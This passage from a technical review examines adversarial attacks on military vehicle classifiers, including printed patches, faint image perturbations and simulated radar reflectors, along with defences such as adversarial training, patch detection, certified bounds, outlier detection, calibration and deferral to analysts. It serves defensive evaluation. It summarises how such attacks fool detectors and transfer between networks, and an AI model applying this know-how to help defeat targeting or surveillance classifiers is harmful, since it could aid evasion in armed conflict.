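In a white-box test, the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights. In a black-box test, the attacker has no access to these and either observes the network's answers or prepares the change on a substitute network. White-box tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but few real opponents would know that much. Some might still know more than developers expect. Goodwin and colleagues point out that in missile defence the opponent controls what the defender's radar observes during the opponent's own flight tests. The opponent may therefore have a good idea of the training data without seeing the classifier.

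The opponent's control over the input matters just as much. An opponent who can alter the image file can set each pixel exactly, after the sensor has recorded the image. An opponent who can alter only the vehicle has to use paint, paper or metal, and the alteration has to work in frame after frame as light, air, distance and viewing angle change. Changes to the file can therefore reveal a weakness in a network without showing that anyone outside the system could exploit it.

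### Evidence from optical and infrared images

Work on overhead images began with *Adversarial examples in remote sensing*, which Czaja and colleagues published in 2018. Yu and Chopra, in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, credit it with examining how the large physical scale of such scenes affects perturbations. In *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (2020), den Hollander and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, extended this work to patches, which are visible patterns that cover a small part of a scene. Much of the early work on overhead patches was purely digital, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) lists several studies that pasted patches into image files without testing them outdoors.

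Yu and Chopra altered the appearance of physical objects, in this case 1/35-scale plastic models of an M2 Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and an M1064 mortar carrier, then photographed them with a smartphone and gave the pictures to a neural network. A camera one metre from such a model has roughly the same view as one 35 metres from the real vehicle. The models were inexpensive, but they can't reproduce haze, long range or the texture of real paint and dirt, so the work is a first exploration and doesn't measure the risk to fielded systems.

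The most informative public experiment used printed patches on real cars. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) retrained YOLOv3, a common detector, on overhead pictures of cars. They filmed a side street from a building at 40 metres and a car park from a drone at 60 metres, with and without patches on up to three cars. They had full knowledge of the detector and made separate patches for each site.

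The patches lowered the average objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that a region contains an object. The results table shows falls of between 25 and 80 per cent across the cars and conditions, although the text gives 85 per cent as the upper figure. Whether the detector then misses a car depends on the car's original score and the detection threshold. If a car normally scores 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector still finds it after a 25 per cent fall, to 0.71, but misses it after an 80 per cent fall, to 0.19.

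The patches had a much larger effect in the side street than in the car park. When the cars were parked in sunlight with the same kind of patch, the white car's score fell by 71 per cent in the side street and 25 per cent in the car park, while the grey car's fell by 75 and 49 per cent. Camera height may explain part of this, but the surroundings and the patches differed too. Movement made less difference, as the grey car's score fell by 66 per cent while it was moving and about 75 per cent while it was parked. Du and colleagues did not vary the viewing angle systematically.

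They also pasted the patches into image files, where the kind that had been weaker outdoors worked better, lowering scores in the side street by 81 per cent compared with 71 for the other kind. Anyone testing only files would have misjudged which patch was more dangerous. Simulated rain, snow, fog and lighting changes each reduced the pasted patches' effect by about 10 percentage points.

The outdoor test did not include a random pattern, which makes its results harder to interpret. In the files, patches of random colours lowered scores by 22 to 29 per cent in the side street and by 51 per cent in the car park, because they covered or cluttered part of the scene. The outdoor reductions for the white and grey cars in the car park were no larger, at 25 and 49 per cent. The comparison is rough because the file and outdoor measures are calculated differently, but it leaves open how much of the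 outdoor effect came from the chosen pattern. The sample is also small, since the 1,084 car-park frames with patches amount to about 43 seconds of video at 25 frames a second.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) returned to the same question, again with YOLOv3. Its table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and contains the same values, and the frame totals also match, so these results add no independent evidence. The experiments on image files are new. The detector's mean average precision was 56.2 per cent on unaltered images, and adversarial patches lowered it to between 4.1 and 10.9 per cent. Random patches lowered it to between 20.0 and 39.7 per cent, so covering or cluttering the scene accounted for much of the drop here too. Simulated weather alone lowered it to 34.2 per cent.

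The ranking of the patches in these experiments depended on the measure. The patch that lowered objectness scores most, by 86 per cent, left the detector with a mean average precision of 7.5 per cent, while another that lowered them by only 54 per cent left it with 4.1 per cent. Woo and Lee prefer the objectness measure because the patches were meant to reduce objectness. For judging reliability, mean average precision is closer to what a user would notice, which is whether the detector finds the vehicles.

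### A hidden change to the image file

TNO's study is the closest of these to military use because it involves military vehicles at long range, but its researchers altered only image files. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, used a public database in which nine vehicles, seven of them military, each drive in a circle at set distances from the cameras. They trained YOLOv3 on this video and added the same faint pattern to every frame. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, which an untrained viewer would be unlikely to notice.

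In the test of range, they prepared the pattern only on daytime infrared video at 1,500 metres and applied it at seven other distances.

| Range in metres | Mean average precision, unaltered (per cent) | With the pattern (per cent) | Reduction (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 | 9 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 81 | 5 | 94 |
| 2,500 | 69 | 15 | 78 |
| 3,000 | 48 | 8 | 84 |
| 3,500 | 50 | 8 | 84 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 1 | 99 |
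| 4,500 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

At 1,000 metres, a barely visible change did about as much harm as moving the vehicle another 3.5 kilometres away. Relative reductions can mislead without their starting values. The 100 per cent reduction at 4,500 metres is a loss of 10 points, while the 90 per cent reduction at 1,000 metres is a loss of 77. The abstract gives the median reduction across ranges as above 95 per cent, but the median of the seven values in the table is 90.

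Random noise of the same strength reduced mean average precision by less than 1 per cent on average, and a version of the pattern with its pixels shuffled reduced it by 16 per cent. These results are much better evidence than the outdoor patch test that the arrangement of the change caused the failure. The pattern's strength also mattered. In a separate comparison, the pattern lowered the score from 59 per cent to 3 per cent at its full strength of 3 per cent, and to 39 per cent at half that strength.

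Van Lier and colleagues then prepared patterns on two of the nine vehicles and applied them to the other seven. Reductions ranged from 94 to 100 per cent in daytime infrared, 78 to 99 per cent in night-time infrared and 55 to 96 per cent in visible light. The vehicles drove in circles, so the video shows them from all sides, but the results combine all viewing directions.

The patterns were far less effective on images from a different camera or time of day.

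| Pattern prepared on (average reduction in per cent) | Applied to infrared, day | Applied to infrared, night | Applied to visible light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97 | 39 | 29 |
| Infrared, night | 42 | 87 | 18 |
| Visible light, day | 7 | 2 | 75 |

Each kind of video had its own trained detector, so the table doesn't show whether a pattern failed because the images looked different, because the network had different weights, or both. The weights may be the greater obstacle for an outsider without the deployed network. Even an insider would need a way to add the pattern to the video inside the system. Van Lier and colleagues consider a successful attack of this kind unlikely on a well-protected military system, but severe if it happened.

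### Why radar restricts the opponent

An opponent without access to the radar system can't change individual pixels in a radar image, because each reflecting object contributes to many of the echoes that the computer combines. The object appears as a bright spot surrounded by weaker traces, whose shape depends on the radar's bandwidth and flight path. An attack on a photograph file can freely brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, but it may be impossible to build an object that would do the same to a radar image.

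Shadows also limit which attacks are physically possible. Almost no radar energy reaches the ground behind a vehicle, so an object there returns very little. An attack that adds bright points to the shadow may therefore work on an edited image file but be impossible to reproduce with real objects.

Ye and colleagues, some of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, built these limits into a test on MSTAR images. They described each added reflector with a standard model of how simple objects scatter radar waves, then discarded any reflector that was not on the vehicle. This rule excludes the shadow and the open ground around the vehicle, where a reflector would be physically possible. Under this rule, their method misled the nine classifiers significantly more often than an earlier method that had ignored it. In one example they illustrate, the earlier method had relied on reflectors in the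 shadow, where a real reflector would return very little signal.

Even this model assumes that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction. Lemeire and colleagues removed that assumption. They calculated how metal reflectors would respond from different directions, ran the results through a simulated radar and added the output to real MSTAR images. The networks labelled about 99 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly. When the attacker did not know the viewing direction, the attack's average success rate against the main network was 69 per cent.

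With the reflectors placed at random, the rate was only 7 per cent. This control shows that the network tolerated most unexpected bright points and failed on particular arrangements of them. If the attacker knew the exact direction, the rate rose to 99 per cent, but that test used the same image on which the attacker had prepared the change, so it is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on new images. With a simpler arrangement and the direction known to within 45 degrees, the rate was 47 per cent. Preparing the change on images from only a few directions, 90 degrees apart, also lowered the rate, from 69 to 37 per cent.

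Lemeire and colleagues also tried changes prepared on one network against another, and success varied with the pair of networks. Changes prepared on their main network caused errors in AlexNet, an older network, 77 per cent of the time, which was more often than in the main network itself. MobileNetV2 was more resistant than the rest. Using a network the attacker does not know therefore gives some protection on average, but does not guarantee it.

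All of these figures depend on the simulation, which adds the reflectors' echoes to the vehicle's. It leaves out waves that bounce between the two, and it doesn't account for the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the range of directions over which the reflectors work. They also had to assume how strong a reflector would be relative to a tank, because MSTAR records brightness on an arbitrary scale. The simulated attacker knows the radar's technical specifications and positions every reflector precisely.

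The background shortcut in MSTAR adds a further difficulty. A network that had learned the vehicle's structure but not the grass might be harder to mislead with added reflectors, or it might be easier, since it would have no other cue. Nobody has repeated the simulation on a collection with varied backgrounds.

Lemeire and colleagues conclude that no one has publicly demonstrated a physical attack of this kind on an imaging radar, and that every evaluation in the field is still a simulation. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them. The only published measurements on full-sized vehicles in this section come from tests of one detector on three civilian cars at two locations.

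### Adversarial training and its cost

In adversarial training, developers adjust the network to make the worst-case loss W small instead of the average loss. This targets the weakness only for the changes in Δ, so a network trained against faint changes to every pixel may not withstand a bold pattern on a small area.

Goodwin and colleagues adapted the method to radar. They simulated images of 715 objects of four simple shapes, including cones and cylinders. They altered the received signal before it was processed into an image, so the result stayed closer to something a radar could record. Their search took a single quick step, which they note can miss a harmful change, so a network that withstands it might still fail against a more thorough search.

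They also describe a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness. A network that fits its most difficult training images very precisely draws a complicated boundary between the classes, and some images end up so close to it that a small change to the image moves them across. Suppose a vehicle's outline identifies its class 90 per cent of the time, and using many faint textures as well raises accuracy to 99 per cent. If an opponent can reverse the textures but can't alter the outline, a network that uses both cues may be wrong nearly every time under attack, while one that uses only the outline is still right 90 per cent of the time.

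Whether adversarial training reduces accuracy in practice depends on the test. Goodwin and colleagues report that the techniques they evaluated, which also included estimating the object's orientation, could raise both accuracy and robustness on their simulated shapes. Adversarial training also helped Camus's networks move from simulated to measured images, with no attack involved. The faint textures there came from the simulator and would have misled the network anyway. Accuracy is more likely to fall when the test images share those textures with the training images, as in the standard MSTAR test. A small loss on that test might therefore be worth accepting, for the same reason as when researchers removed the grass.

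### Filters and patch detectors

A filter is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. The faint pattern in TNO's experiment contained fine detail that a camera lens would normally blur. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that this detail might make the attack detectable, because it makes compressed files larger and shows up when software separates an image into coarse and fine components. Blurring the image would remove some of the pattern, but a vehicle several kilometres away covers few pixels, and blurring also removes the detail that distinguishes it from other vehicles.

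The test of a filter has to assume that the opponent knows about it. If g is the filter, the right question is how large

max over δ in Δ of L(f(g(x + δ)), y)

can become. Many tests instead find a harmful δ for the unprotected classifier f and check whether g removes it. That measures protection against an opponent who has not noticed the filter. One who has noticed it can look for changes that survive blurring. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested MagNet, a defence that detects unusual inputs and moves others closer to normal images, and found that it was not robust once the attack took it into account.

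Patches need a different defence because they cover only one area. Woo and Lee describe a method by Jing and colleagues that finds and removes patches without prior knowledge of the attack. They also cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, which found that locating a patch accurately does not reliably restore detection. Removing the patch also removes whatever part of the vehicle it covered. Developers should therefore report both how accurately the defence locates patches and how many vehicles the detector finds afterwards.

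False alarms also limit patch detectors, since cargo, tarpaulins and unit markings can look unusual. As with rare targets, most flags are false if patches are rare. If one vehicle in 1,000 carries a patch, and the detector flags 95 per cent of those vehicles and 1 per cent of the others, fewer than 9 per cent of its flags are correct. An opponent could also try to make a patch look like something ordinary, though this would weaken its effect.

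Woo and Lee also suggest comparing successive frames, since a patch may disturb some frames more than others. The same idea applies to radar images taken from different directions. If a change misleads the classifier in 69 per cent of views and three views fail independently, at least two will be wrong 77 per cent of the time, so a majority vote would do worse than a single view. All three will be wrong only 33 per cent of the time, though, and in 64 per cent of cases the classifier will be right in some views and wrong in others. Sending conflicting results to an analyst would catch those cases. Real views of one altered vehicle would probably fail together more often than this calculation assumes, and the analyst would also have to review conflicting results that no alteration had caused.

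### What a certified bound guarantees

A certified defence proves that no change within Δ can alter the label of a given image. Robust accuracy is at least the share of images with both a correct label and such a proof, even if the opponent knows exactly how the defence works.

Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain a proof. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise of standard deviation σ, and declares the most frequent label. If that label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no change with a total length below

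R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. With brightness running from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. A change of 8 levels out of 255 to every pixel of an 88 by 88 chip, the strength of TNO's pattern, has a length of about 2.8, nearly five times the guaranteed limit. To cover it at the same p, σ would have to be about 1.2, and noise that strong would bury the vehicle. For changes spread over a whole image, the guarantee is sound but often too small to be useful.

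Another kind of proof can show that no patch of a given size will change a label. Suppose a classifier casts 88 votes on a chip 88 pixels wide, basing each on a different vertical strip 8 pixels wide. A patch 6 pixels wide overlaps 13 strips, so it can change at most 13 votes. Moving a vote from the leading class to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so the label is safe if the lead exceeds 26. A result of 60 votes to 25 meets this test with a lead of 35, but 52 to 30 fails with a lead of 22, even if the label is correct. The method lowers accuracy on unaltered images because each vote relies on only a narrow slice of the vehicle.

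Neither proof applies easily to physical changes. Both cover image changes of a stated length or width, but an opponent adds an object to the scene. A strong radar reflector can affect pixels well beyond its own position, and a printed patch covers more pixels as the camera gets closer. Before relying on either proof, developers would have to show that every object they are worried about produces an image change within the certified set.

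### The DARPA programmes

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced the GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019. Its aim was to develop defences that work against broad classes of attack, since a defence built for one known attack can fail against the next. GARD also supported shared evaluation tools, which make results easier to compare. These included Armory, software for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in everyday settings. Tests on military vehicles at military ranges are still needed because everyday photographs can't represent those conditions.

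A later DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team, a group that plays the opponent, with the tools and skills to assess complete AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. Unlike a fixed set of altered images, a red team can change its approach when an attack fails. It can also test whether misleading a detector makes any difference once tracking software and human operators are involved.

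### Fragile attacks or undemanding tests

There is a good case that these attacks are fragile outside the laboratory. TNO's patterns lost most of their effect on another camera or at another time of day, even with direct access to the image file. Outdoors, the same kind of patch lowered one car's score by 71 per cent in one place and 25 per cent in another. Randomly arranged reflectors misled the simulated radar classifier only 7 per cent of the time, so they have to be placed correctly, and Lemeire and colleagues note that the placement is no longer correct if the vehicle shifts relative to the reflectors. An opponent who can't observe the classifier's output would not know whether an attack had worked. Nets and decoys don't require any of this information, and they can also deceive human observers.

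The opposing view is that fixed test conditions understate the danger. In most of these studies, researchers prepared a change once and measured it under conditions chosen in advance, whereas an opponent can revise it after each failure and wait for favourable conditions. *CBA* (2023) describes physical attacks on overhead detectors as scarce and too weak, because researchers had adapted them from general methods. If so, the published rates come from an early stage of the work. Some results also carried over to new conditions better than the view that these attacks are fragile would predict. One of TNO's patterns, prepared at a single range, worked from 1 to 4.5 kilometres, and another, prepared on two vehicles, worked on the other seven.

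The two views partly concern different opponents. Changes carried over well between ranges and vehicles when the attacker knew the network, but poorly between TNO's separately trained detectors. In the radar simulation, however, some changes carried over to a different network without any loss of effect. The most important factor is therefore how similar an opponent's substitute would be to the deployed classifier. Developers probably increase that similarity when they start from the same public network and the same few public datasets.

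A controlled test could narrow the disagreement without helping an opponent much. Testers would image the same vehicles on the same day unaltered, with a random pattern, and with a pattern designed to deceive the classifier. The random pattern would show how many misses come merely from covering part of the vehicle. Testers would keep the deployed network hidden from the group playing the opponent, let that group revise its pattern between trials, and report misses separately for each vehicle, range and viewing direction. If the designed pattern did no better than the random one after several revisions, the view that such attacks are fragile would gain real support. For radar, the public record does not yet contain even a single flight over an altered vehicle.

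## Unknown objects and misplaced confidence

A classifier can choose only among the labels it has, so it will mislabel a vehicle of a type missing from its list, even if an opponent has not altered the vehicle. Zhou and colleagues regard such encounters as inevitable once a system is in use. The system can limit the damage by detecting that the object is unlike its training data and withholding the label, or by reporting confidence low enough to make the user cautious, but an ordinary network does neither reliably.

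### Why an unknown object can get a high score

The softmax function converts a network's raw outputs into scores that add up to 1 across the listed classes. The scores depend only on the differences between the raw outputs, so adding the same number to every output doesn't change them. Suppose a network's raw outputs for tank, military truck and civilian truck are 12, 9 and 9 when it is shown a familiar tank, and 2, −1 and −1 when it is shown a new missile launcher. In both cases the top softmax score is e³/(e³ + 2), or 91 per cent. The launcher matches all three classes much less well than the tank does, but the softmax scores don't reflect this.

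The score can rise as an object becomes less familiar. A network computes its raw outputs from features, the measurements that its earlier layers extract from the image. If an unusually bright vehicle doubles the value of every feature, outputs of 3, 0 and 0 become roughly 6, 0 and 0, and the top score rises from 91 to 99.5 per cent.

Inkawhich (2021), in *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods*, attributes misplaced confidence on unknown objects to the way developers train these networks. Training rewards accurate, highly confident predictions on the known classes and includes no other objects, so nothing discourages high confidence on unknown ones.

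### From confuser tests to outlier training

Radar researchers were testing for this problem before deep networks came into use. Their tests included "confusers", vehicles for which the developers had no training images. In a typical MSTAR test, they set a threshold at which the system accepted about 90 per cent of the known targets, then counted how many confusers it also accepted. Systems that matched images to stored templates could reject an image that fitted none of them well, but not a confuser that fitted one reasonably well, such as the two vehicles that Thompson's system mostly labelled "BTR-70" in side views.

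Later classifiers were designed to enclose the known classes more tightly. Scherreik and colleagues applied Weibull-calibrated support vector machines to MSTAR, according to *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024). These machines estimate where a class ends from the most extreme scores of the training examples, so an object far from every class can get a low probability for all of them.

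The simplest method for a deep network is to reject an image if its top softmax score is below a threshold. This works when an unknown object gets similar scores for several classes, but it can't separate the launcher from the tank in the example. A variant called ODIN divides the raw outputs by a large number, often 1,000, before applying softmax. ODIN can't separate them either, because its score depends on how far the top output exceeds the average, which is the same for both.

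The energy score keeps the overall size of the outputs:

E(x) = −log Σk exp z(k)

*Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025) describes the expected pattern as low energy for known data and high energy for unknown data. The tank has an energy of −12.1 and the launcher −2.1, so a threshold between them would reject the launcher. The unusually bright vehicle would still cause an error, because doubling the classifier's outputs for it lowers its energy from −3.1 to −6.0 and makes it look more familiar.

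Distance methods use an image's features instead of its class scores. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, scaled each image's features to a total length of 1 and measured the distance to the nearest reference image. They flagged an image as an outlier if this distance exceeded the 99th percentile for the reference images. Because of the scaling, doubling all of an image's features does not change its distance. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far an image is from the nearest class centre, relative to how much the features of known vehicles normally vary.

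Outlier exposure changes the training itself. Developers add images x̃ of other objects and minimise

H(f(x), y) + λ H(f(x̃), U)

where H is the usual classification loss, f(x) is the network's softmax output, U gives every class the same probability and λ sets the weight of the added images. With ten classes, the network learns to give each class about 10 per cent when it sees an outlier. This helps in use only if the network treats new unknown objects like the outliers in training. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that the range of possible unknown objects is very large, so no training collection can represent all of it.

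### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Researchers usually report two measures of how well a score separates known from unknown objects. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known object scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall is the share of unknown objects that the system accepts as known when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of the known ones.

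Suppose a test has 20 known vehicles and 5 unknown ones. The unknown vehicles score 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.80 for familiarity. The four lowest-scoring known vehicles score 0.40, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.65, and the other 16 score above 0.80. Pairing each known vehicle with each unknown one gives 100 pairs. The known vehicle scores higher in 90 of them, so AUROC is 90 per cent. To accept 19 of the 20 known vehicles, the threshold has to be 0.52, and three of the five unknown vehicles also pass. The false-positive rate is therefore 60 per cent, despite the high AUROC. A few unusual known vehicles are enough to cause this, because the threshold has to be low enough to accept most of them.

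### Unknown vehicles that resemble known ones

Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, combined outlier exposure with adversarial training to teach the network to give low-confidence predictions on outliers, even after small adversarial changes to their images. On SAMPLE, a dataset of paired simulated and measured radar images, this nearly doubled detection performance over the baseline in key settings. It also worked well when all the training images of known vehicles were simulated.

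*Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed results by vehicle. It used the same training method with far fewer outliers, 2,048 images of ships and 443 of military vehicles. The researchers removed each of SAMPLE's ten vehicles in turn from the known classes and tested whether the system rejected it. The training data was 10 per cent measured and 90 per cent simulated. At 95 per cent recall, the system accepted as known 81 per cent of the images of the M548, a tracked cargo carrier, and 77 per cent of those of the T-72.

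When Geng and colleagues removed both trucks in SAMPLE, the M548 and the M35, from the class list, the system rejected nearly all images of both. This suggests that the M548 had been hard to reject mainly because the list still included another truck. But they also note that the two trucks look strikingly different in the images and that some simulated images are poor, so resemblance may not be the whole explanation.

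Adding 1,146 more outlier images, of a bulldozer and a ZIL-131 truck, raised average rejection by 4 percentage points but lowered rejection of the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun by about 8.

Objects that look nothing like a vehicle are much easier to reject. Rainey and colleagues tested their distance method on 7,200 photographs of small objects and 7,200 images of random noise, and it flagged every one of them in all four networks they analysed. This result does not show that the method would flag a new type of tank. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty outside radar, where a classifier trained on some bird species makes it extremely hard to detect a new one. A detection rate therefore means little unless the report states which unknown objects were tested. For military use, the hardest and most relevant cases are vehicles of the same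 general type as those on the list.

### Known vehicles that look unknown

New conditions can also make a known vehicle look unfamiliar. Geng and colleagues trained a network on measured images that excluded the M1 tank, then changed the ground around the known vehicles in the test images. The false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall rose from 1.3 to 79.4 per cent, while AUROC fell only from 99.6 to 83.0. The known vehicles looked less familiar, so the threshold had to be much lower to accept 95 per cent of them, and most images of the M1 were then accepted too. Training with varied backgrounds reduced the false-positive rate to 13.4 per cent.

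In that test, the testers could adjust the threshold to the conditions because they could tell which vehicles were known. A deployed system keeps the threshold its developers chose, so a change of ground would cause it to reject many known vehicles. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) adds that a threshold tuned on a few test samples becomes less accurate as more kinds of unknown target appear.

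Rainey and colleagues asked whether their distance method could at least indicate when the classifier's labels were unreliable. They trained 50 copies of one network on simulated SAMPLE images with heavy random noise, then examined four copies that ranged from the least to the most accurate on measured images. The table gives the range across those four.

| Test images | Flagged as outliers (per cent) | Correctly labelled (per cent) |
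|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92 | 91–99 |
| Measured, depression angles of 13.5° to 17.5° | 16–32 | 69–87 |
| Measured, about 30° | 82–96 | 26–81 |

The clean simulated images look very different from the noisy training images, but the vehicles in them are easier to recognise. Out-of-distribution detection flagged this difference even though it didn't reduce accuracy. At about 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, although the set at that angle contains only 114 images of two vehicles. Rainey and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection can't replace measuring accuracy.

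The flags still have some use. On measured images at the lower angles, all four networks were more accurate on unflagged images than on flagged ones. The most accurate network correctly labelled 91.7 per cent of the unflagged images and 77.8 per cent of the flagged ones.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to new conditions. According to Rainey and colleagues, Ahmed and Courville argue that only new classes matter in practice, because a good classifier should tolerate changed conditions. Rainey and colleagues reply that such classifiers do not seem to exist yet. The large performance losses on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes and angles support their reply. A detector that ignored those changes would fail to flag many wrong labels for vehicles from known classes.

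### Calibration before and after a shift

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Among labels with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be right. To measure the mismatch, testers sort N images into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σb (nb/N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where nb is the number of images in group b. Temperature scaling is a common correction. It divides all the raw outputs by one number T before applying softmax:

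p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σj exp(z(j)/T)

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw outputs by a number, T, before a softmax converts them to confidence scores. For three classes with outputs of 3, 0 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the top score from 91 to 69 per cent. Developers choose the T that makes the scores best fit the correct labels on a validation set. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the method changes the confidence scores but not the predicted label.

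In the following invented example, a classifier is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 validation images taken under its training conditions, then labels 1,000 images taken in a new place.

| Stated confidence | Images, training conditions | Correct | Images, new place | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 800 | 760 (95 per cent) | 600 | 420 (70 per cent) |
| 60 per cent | 200 | 120 (60 per cent) | 400 | 160 (40 per cent) |

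In the training conditions, average confidence and accuracy are both 88 per cent, and the calibration error is zero. In the new place, average confidence falls only to 81 per cent, while accuracy falls to 58 per cent. The calibration error there is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 20, or 23 percentage points. The gap was much larger in a US Air Force experiment, with about 90 per cent confidence and 25 per cent accuracy. The value of T came from the old conditions, and choosing a better one would require labelled images from the new place.

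Shaya's main network lost 74 points of accuracy between its training scenes and new ones, so its average confidence would have had to fall by the same amount to stay calibrated. He describes the wrong labels in his incomplete-library experiment as confident but reports no confidence scores, so the actual gap between confidence and accuracy is unknown.

Temperature scaling cannot produce calibrated confidence for objects outside the classifier's set of classes. Every label the classifier can give such an object is wrong, so its confidence should be zero, but with ten classes, the top softmax score is never below 10 per cent.

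### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Developers take n labelled calibration images that they did not use for training and calculate a misfit for each:

s = 1 − p(y)

where p(y) is the softmax score of the correct class. To reach a coverage of 1 − α, they sort the misfits from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit q. For each new image, the system returns every class k for which 1 − p(k) is at most q.

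With 99 calibration images and a target of 90 per cent, q is the 90th smallest misfit. If q is 0.70, the system returns every class with a score of at least 0.30. For an image with scores of 0.55 for tank, 0.40 for military truck and 0.05 for civilian truck, it returns the set of tank and military truck. An analyst can then see that the system has not ruled out a military truck, which a single label would have hidden.

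The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. The new image's misfit is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is within the limit at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds for any classifier, although a poor one will return larger sets.

A shift breaks the assumption because new images tend to have larger misfits than the calibration images. If the correct class scores below 0.30 for 40 per cent of vehicles at a new site, coverage there is 60 per cent. The failure can go unnoticed when an overconfident network returns small sets that leave out the correct class. Unlisted vehicles reduce coverage further because no set can contain their true label. If they make up 20 per cent of traffic and coverage of the listed vehicles is still 90 per cent, overall coverage is 72 per cent.

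Near-duplicate images can break the assumption even when conditions look the same. If the calibration images show the same individual vehicles as the training images, their misfits will probably be smaller than those for other vehicles of the same models. Calibration should therefore use vehicles and sites that do not appear in the training images.

The 90 per cent coverage is also an average over all classes, so coverage could be much lower for a rare launcher than for a common truck. Developers can set a separate limit for each class, but guaranteeing 95 per cent coverage then requires at least 19 calibration images of each class. With fewer images of a class, they can keep the guarantee only by including that class in every set.

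### Deciding when to defer

Withholding a label has a cost, because someone else then has to identify the object or act without an identification. Let p be the probability that the label is correct, c(e) the cost of a wrong label and c(r) the cost of having an analyst review the image. If the analyst is always right, the system should defer when

(1 − p) × c(e) > c(r)

If one error is as bad as ten reviews, the system should label an image only when p, the probability that the label is correct, is at least 90 per cent. This rule requires calibrated confidence. In the invented example, the system labels the images on which its confidence is 95 per cent and defers the rest for review. In the training conditions, it labels 80 per cent of images and gets 5 per cent of those wrong. In the new place, it labels 60 per cent and gets 30 per cent of those wrong. Each automatic label there is, on average,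 three times as bad as a review, so the system should have deferred every image.

The analysts' workload would also double. With 10,000 images a day and 30 seconds per review, they would spend about 17 hours a day on deferred images in the training conditions and 33 in the new place. Managers might respond by lowering the confidence threshold, which would produce more wrong labels just when the classifier is least reliable. They would do better to treat a sudden rise in deferrals as a warning that conditions have changed.

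Rainey and colleagues' most accurate network mislabelled 172 of 1,345 measured images, or 12.8 per cent. The distance method flagged 432 of the images, including 96 of those errors. If an analyst had reviewed the flagged images, the error rate on the remaining automatic labels would have been 8.3 per cent, but the analyst would also have had to review 336 images that the network had labelled correctly.

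When unknown vehicles are rare, they make up a much smaller share of the vehicles deferred to analysts. Suppose one vehicle in 200 is of an unlisted type that is as hard to reject as the M548. Among 10,000 vehicles, a system set to 95 per cent recall would defer about 498 known vehicles and 10 unknown ones, and would give about 40 unknown vehicles a known label. Inkawhich proposes updating the detector with images collected during deployment, and found that a small number could improve it quickly. The analysts' reviews could supply such images, but not of the 40 unknown vehicles that were never deferred.

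Shaya proposes deferring to an analyst when the viewing angle is far from that of a class's nearest library image. This rule uses information that doesn't depend on the network. He has not tested it or chosen a limit for the gap between the angles, but his accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of the trade-off between accuracy and analysts' workload. Suppose the library shows every vehicle only at a depression angle of 30 degrees, and images arrive equally often at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. A system that labelled everything would be about 62 per cent accurate. Deferring images with a gap of more than 15 degrees would leave 75 per cent of images to be labelled automatically, at 72 per cent accuracy. Deferring every image not taken at 30 degrees would raise that accuracy to 88 per cent, but analysts would have to review three images out of four.

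The estimate assumes that all classes have the same gaps, but in Shaya's incomplete-library experiment the gaps differed between classes. The rule also does not protect against a vehicle missing from the class list. A new launcher seen at 30 degrees would pass the check, because the library has images of every listed vehicle at that angle.

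## Checking one sensor against another

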